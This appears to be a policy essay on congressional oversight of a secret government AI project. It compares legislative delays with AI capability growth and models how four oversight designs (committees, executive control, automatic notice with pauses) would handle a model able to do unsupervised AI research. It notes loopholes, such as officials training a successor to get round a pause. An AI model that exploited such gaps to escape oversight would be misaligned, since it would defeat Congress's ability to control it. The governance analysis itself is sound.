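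The FRONTIER Act, the package's main safety bill, was still changing in late November. Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would let stricter state laws stand, but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Obernolte still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Keith reported on 2 December, 181 days after the draft appeared, that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law (*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Neither chamber is known to have held a floor vote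 on the package.

The number of committees explains only part of this delay, because the same Congress moved faster on energy. In September, senators introduced a bill to speed up energy project permits, and on 9 November they voted 73 to 25 to advance it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The House sent it to the President on 1 December. Opponents quoted in Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026) complained that it had skipped the usual Senate hearings. Congress can evidently bypass its committees without a national emergency when leaders want a bill badly enough.

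None of the four oversight designs exists yet, so slow lawmaking would do the most harm before an emergency, by delaying their creation. According to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*, vetoes, filibusters and disagreements among Democrats may keep many AI proposals from becoming law before the 2028 elections. If Congress waits until a secret project alarms it, members will have to write the rules while the project continues.

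### Legal clocks and AI progress

METR reported in January 2026 that the length of tasks AI systems can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In June, Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months. Over 60 days, the usual limit under the War Powers Resolution, task length would grow by a factor of about 1.4 at Anthropic's rate and 1.6 at METR's. Over 90 days, it would grow by a factor of about 1.7 at Anthropic's rate and 2 at METR's.

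The table applies both rates to the time Congress took over each measure, counted from the first draft.

| Measure | Days | Growth if doubling takes four months | Growth if doubling takes 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization of force, 2001 | 6 | 1.03 times | 1.05 times |
| Bank rescue, 2008 | 13 | 1.08 times | 1.11 times |
| Energy permits, 2026 | At most 91, to reach the President | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
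| AI package, 2026 | 181, with no law | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1945–46 | 302 | 5.6 times | 10.5 times |

These rates are very uncertain. METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019 is about 196 days, which would give only 1.9-fold growth in 181 days. A correction to its method in March 2026 cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR also can't reliably measure the strongest models, so nobody knows whether they have kept to the trend.

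Even an accurate rate would be a poor guide to a particular secret project. A system that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, and abilities often jump when a new model finishes training. A system that did its own research might improve much faster than public models have, or a chip shortage might hold it back.

The comparison also assumes that the project keeps training while Congress deliberates. If the law pauses the project, its system's capabilities stay roughly the same, but the project forgoes progress and may lose ground to rivals. After a 30-day pause, the longest tasks the system could do would be about 16% to 21% shorter than without the pause, at the two rates in the table. That loss may be acceptable if it avoids an irreversible mistake, unless a rival is very close behind.

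### One event under four designs

Suppose a secret government laboratory tests a new model on a Monday, day 0. A tester records that the model can probably do most AI research without human help. The President wants the model to start designing its successor, unsupervised, on day 14. Congress is in session, and the law doesn't require both houses to approve the step.

Under the joint committee design, the director owes the committee the test results but has no fixed deadline. If he is prompt, its 18 members and 20 staff might have them by day 5. The staff could rerun part of the test by day 9, and members could question the director in a closed hearing the next day. If the statute lists unsupervised research among the steps that require 30 days' notice, the President can't lawfully begin it until about day 35. Otherwise he can begin it on day 14. The committee could send an identical bill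 to both chambers, but the President could veto it, and the next yearly authorization might be months away. If the 18 members wanted faster progress, as the atomic committee's members did, nobody else in Congress would know enough to object.

Under the design with several strengthened committees, officials would put the results in a shared archive, and 28 legislators and 28 experts might see them by day 5. By day 7 the experts might have compared the records and caught a false statement. The committees could demand documents and hold separate hearings. But by day 10 the Armed Services Committee might want to proceed while the Energy Committee wanted to stop, and the President could lawfully go ahead on day 14.

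Under executive control, the President might wait until day 13 to brief the Gang of Eight. They could object in person or write a letter, as Senator Rockefeller did in 2003, but they couldn't ask an engineer whether the test was sound. The party leaders among them could threaten to hold up other bills the President wanted, though they would struggle to explain the delay to colleagues who didn't know the secret. The President could also move his date forward to day 1.

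An expert board would change this result. If the law required four of the board's five members to approve any new permission, two members could block the step as soon as the board met, perhaps on day 8. No committee could act as quickly. The refusal would work only if the project obeyed it, and Congress might not hear of a violation.

Under automatic notice, further training of the system stops as soon as the tester records the event. The designated members must receive a first notice by day 2 and a full report by day 14. If the director sent the full report on day 2, the pause could end on day 12. But letting the system change its own training would still require 30 days' notice. If officials also gave that notice on day 2, the President could lawfully allow the change from day 32. By then Congress could have held hearings and passed a resolution against it, but the President could veto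 the resolution.

| Design | Who in Congress knows, and when | What they can lawfully do | Earliest lawful start | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One joint committee | 18 members and 20 staff, about day 5 | Rerun tests, hold a hearing, send one bill to both chambers | Day 14, or about day 35 with a waiting period | Members want the project to hurry |
| Several committees | 28 members and 28 experts, about day 5 | Compare records, hold hearings, propose bills | Day 14 | Committees disagree |
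| Executive control | Eight leaders, day 13 or later | Object privately, hold up other business | Day 1, unless an expert board refuses | Leaders can't check what they hear |
| Automatic notice | Designated members and cleared staff, day 2 | Read the test records, question officials, propose a resolution | Day 32 | Nobody records the suspicion |

The day 5 estimates are optimistic, because an official who disliked the duty could take weeks to comply. Automatic notice is therefore clearly better for informing Congress quickly. It delays the President only because the model clause also contains a waiting period. A joint committee with the same notice and waiting period could do as well.

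This example also shows two gaps in the model clause. First, the pause applies to further training of the system itself, so officials could argue that they may still train a successor. The clause should also cover any model that the paused system helps to design. Second, the President may limit a notice to the Gang of Eight for 14 days, which here means until day 16. If that limit also covered the full report, the ten days for reading it could end on day 12, before the other designated members had seen it. Those ten days should begin only when every designated member has the report. The pause would then last until day 26.

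Even if both houses had to approve unsupervised research, the President could begin it on day 14 under any of the designs, as long as they voted in time. The votes of 2001 and 2008 show that they could act that quickly.

### If the notice arrives during a recess

The results would be worse if Congress were away. On 3 September 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled two weeks of House votes, which left four days of business between the end of that week and the November elections, according to The Pulse of NH's *Speaker Johnson, in reversal, cancels House votes* (2026). Saxena reported that 107 Democrats asked Johnson to keep the House in session and vote on AI safeguards. McDaniel (2026), in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, reported that the House went home anyway and would not return until after the elections.

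The break lasted more than six weeks. If a project had sent Congress a notice on 18 September, a waiting period of 30 calendar days would have ended on 18 October, while representatives were still campaigning. Leaders can recall members early, but they would have to give a reason to members who don't know the secret, without revealing it. A better rule would let the chair or senior minority member summon the designated members within 48 hours, and would not let the waiting period end until each chamber had been in session for at least five days.

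### Which decisions can't wait

Officials must be able to do some things within minutes, such as disconnecting a runaway system, shutting it down, changing stolen passwords and warning the owners of computers under attack. They also can't wait for a vote before defending against an attack already under way. In all these cases, they should act first and notify Congress afterwards.

Larger training runs, broad internet access, unsupervised research and the use of AI against citizens can all wait for Congress. In the example, the President chose to act on day 14, though nothing forced him to act then.

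A close race with a rival is the hardest case. A 30-day wait would use up half of the American lead if China were 60 days behind, and could put China ahead if it were ten days behind. Officials who wanted to hurry would have an incentive to say the lead was short, and the wartime leaders never learned that Germany was far from a bomb. A President who asks Congress to shorten a wait should therefore have to give the designated members the intelligence behind the request, including any estimate that contradicts it. Sometimes that intelligence would justify a quick vote, but it wouldn't show that the system was safe.

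### Preparing before the event

Preparation can save more time than hurrying a debate. Suppose Congress received its first notice with no arrangements in place. It might take three days to find and brief the right members, another 14 to get an outside specialist admitted to the project, and a week to reach the next committee meeting. Even if the notice arrived on day 0, members would not question officials with expert help until day 24, ten days after the President's planned start.

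If specialists already had access and members held a secure meeting every week, the average wait would be three and a half days and the longest seven. A regular meeting also protects secrecy, since reporters notice when legislators suddenly call a closed meeting. During a recess, members could read notices in secure rooms at military bases near their homes, if Congress and the Pentagon had arranged it beforehand.

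Rules agreed in advance reduce the need to bargain during a crisis. In 2001 the Senate acted quickly under a unanimous consent agreement, which a single senator could have blocked. An expedited procedure would reduce that risk. Congress could also draft the resolution beforehand, with blanks for the system, the permitted step and the expiry date, so members could spend their time on the evidence.

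Committees can start practising how to handle urgent reports before there is a statute. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five leading AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. The companies can decline, and the request doesn't cover a secret government laboratory. But committees would learn from it whether they could receive an urgent technical report and understand it within a few days.

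A classified project could send Congress a practice notice twice a year, without warning. Congressional staff would time how long it takes to reach every designated member, open the test records, gather the members in a secure room and prepare a resolution for a vote. A rehearsal might reveal that a specialist's clearance had expired, or that only one aide knew how to open the test records. The project's officials should take part too, because delays could just as easily start with them.

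Rehearsal cannot remove the time needed to examine a model properly. If four specialists need three weeks to review a full report, finishing within ten days would take at least nine, even if they could divide the work perfectly. Some experiments would take just as long with more people. Congress should either assign enough staff to urgent reviews or allow a longer pause when a key test is unfinished.

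### Why some delay is useful

Defenders of Congress also argue that slower can be better, because delay gives people time to find mistakes and object. In 2001, the White House's first draft would have let the President use force "to deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression", even those with no link to the September attacks. Legislators removed that authority in two days. Tom Daschle, then the Senate majority leader, later wrote that the administration tried to add the words "in the United States" minutes before the vote and that he refused. The Congressional Research Service notes that this isn't in the official record. If Daschle's account is right, his refusal kept Congress from approving broad military powers at home.

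The rush also had drawbacks. The Senate had agreed to hold no more votes until the middle of the next week, so any House amendment would have delayed the resolution by several days. The House rejected a motion by Representative John Tierney that would have led to reports from the President every 60 days. Members might have rejected it anyway, but the schedule gave them another reason to accept the Senate's text.

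Congress used its 13 days better in 2008. The Treasury's original request would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions. The final law allowed some court review, released the money in stages, and created a special inspector general and an oversight panel. Congress made some of these changes before the House's first vote, so those didn't depend on the panic that followed. In 1946 a much longer delay helped supporters of civilian control win, although by then the United States already had the bomb and no other country did.

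A recent AI bill also shows how quick drafting can leave gaps. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to report certain incidents within 15 days and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. Its sponsors had time to correct this, since the bill was still in committee on 26 November, 126 days after its introduction.

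A 30-day wait would slow the project without making it safer if members never opened the test records, and an opposition party could use the wait simply to embarrass the President. A statute could discourage both by requiring the technical staff to report their findings by day 20 and each chamber to vote by day 30. If the staff's findings were late, the President could ask Congress to end the wait early but couldn't shorten it alone.
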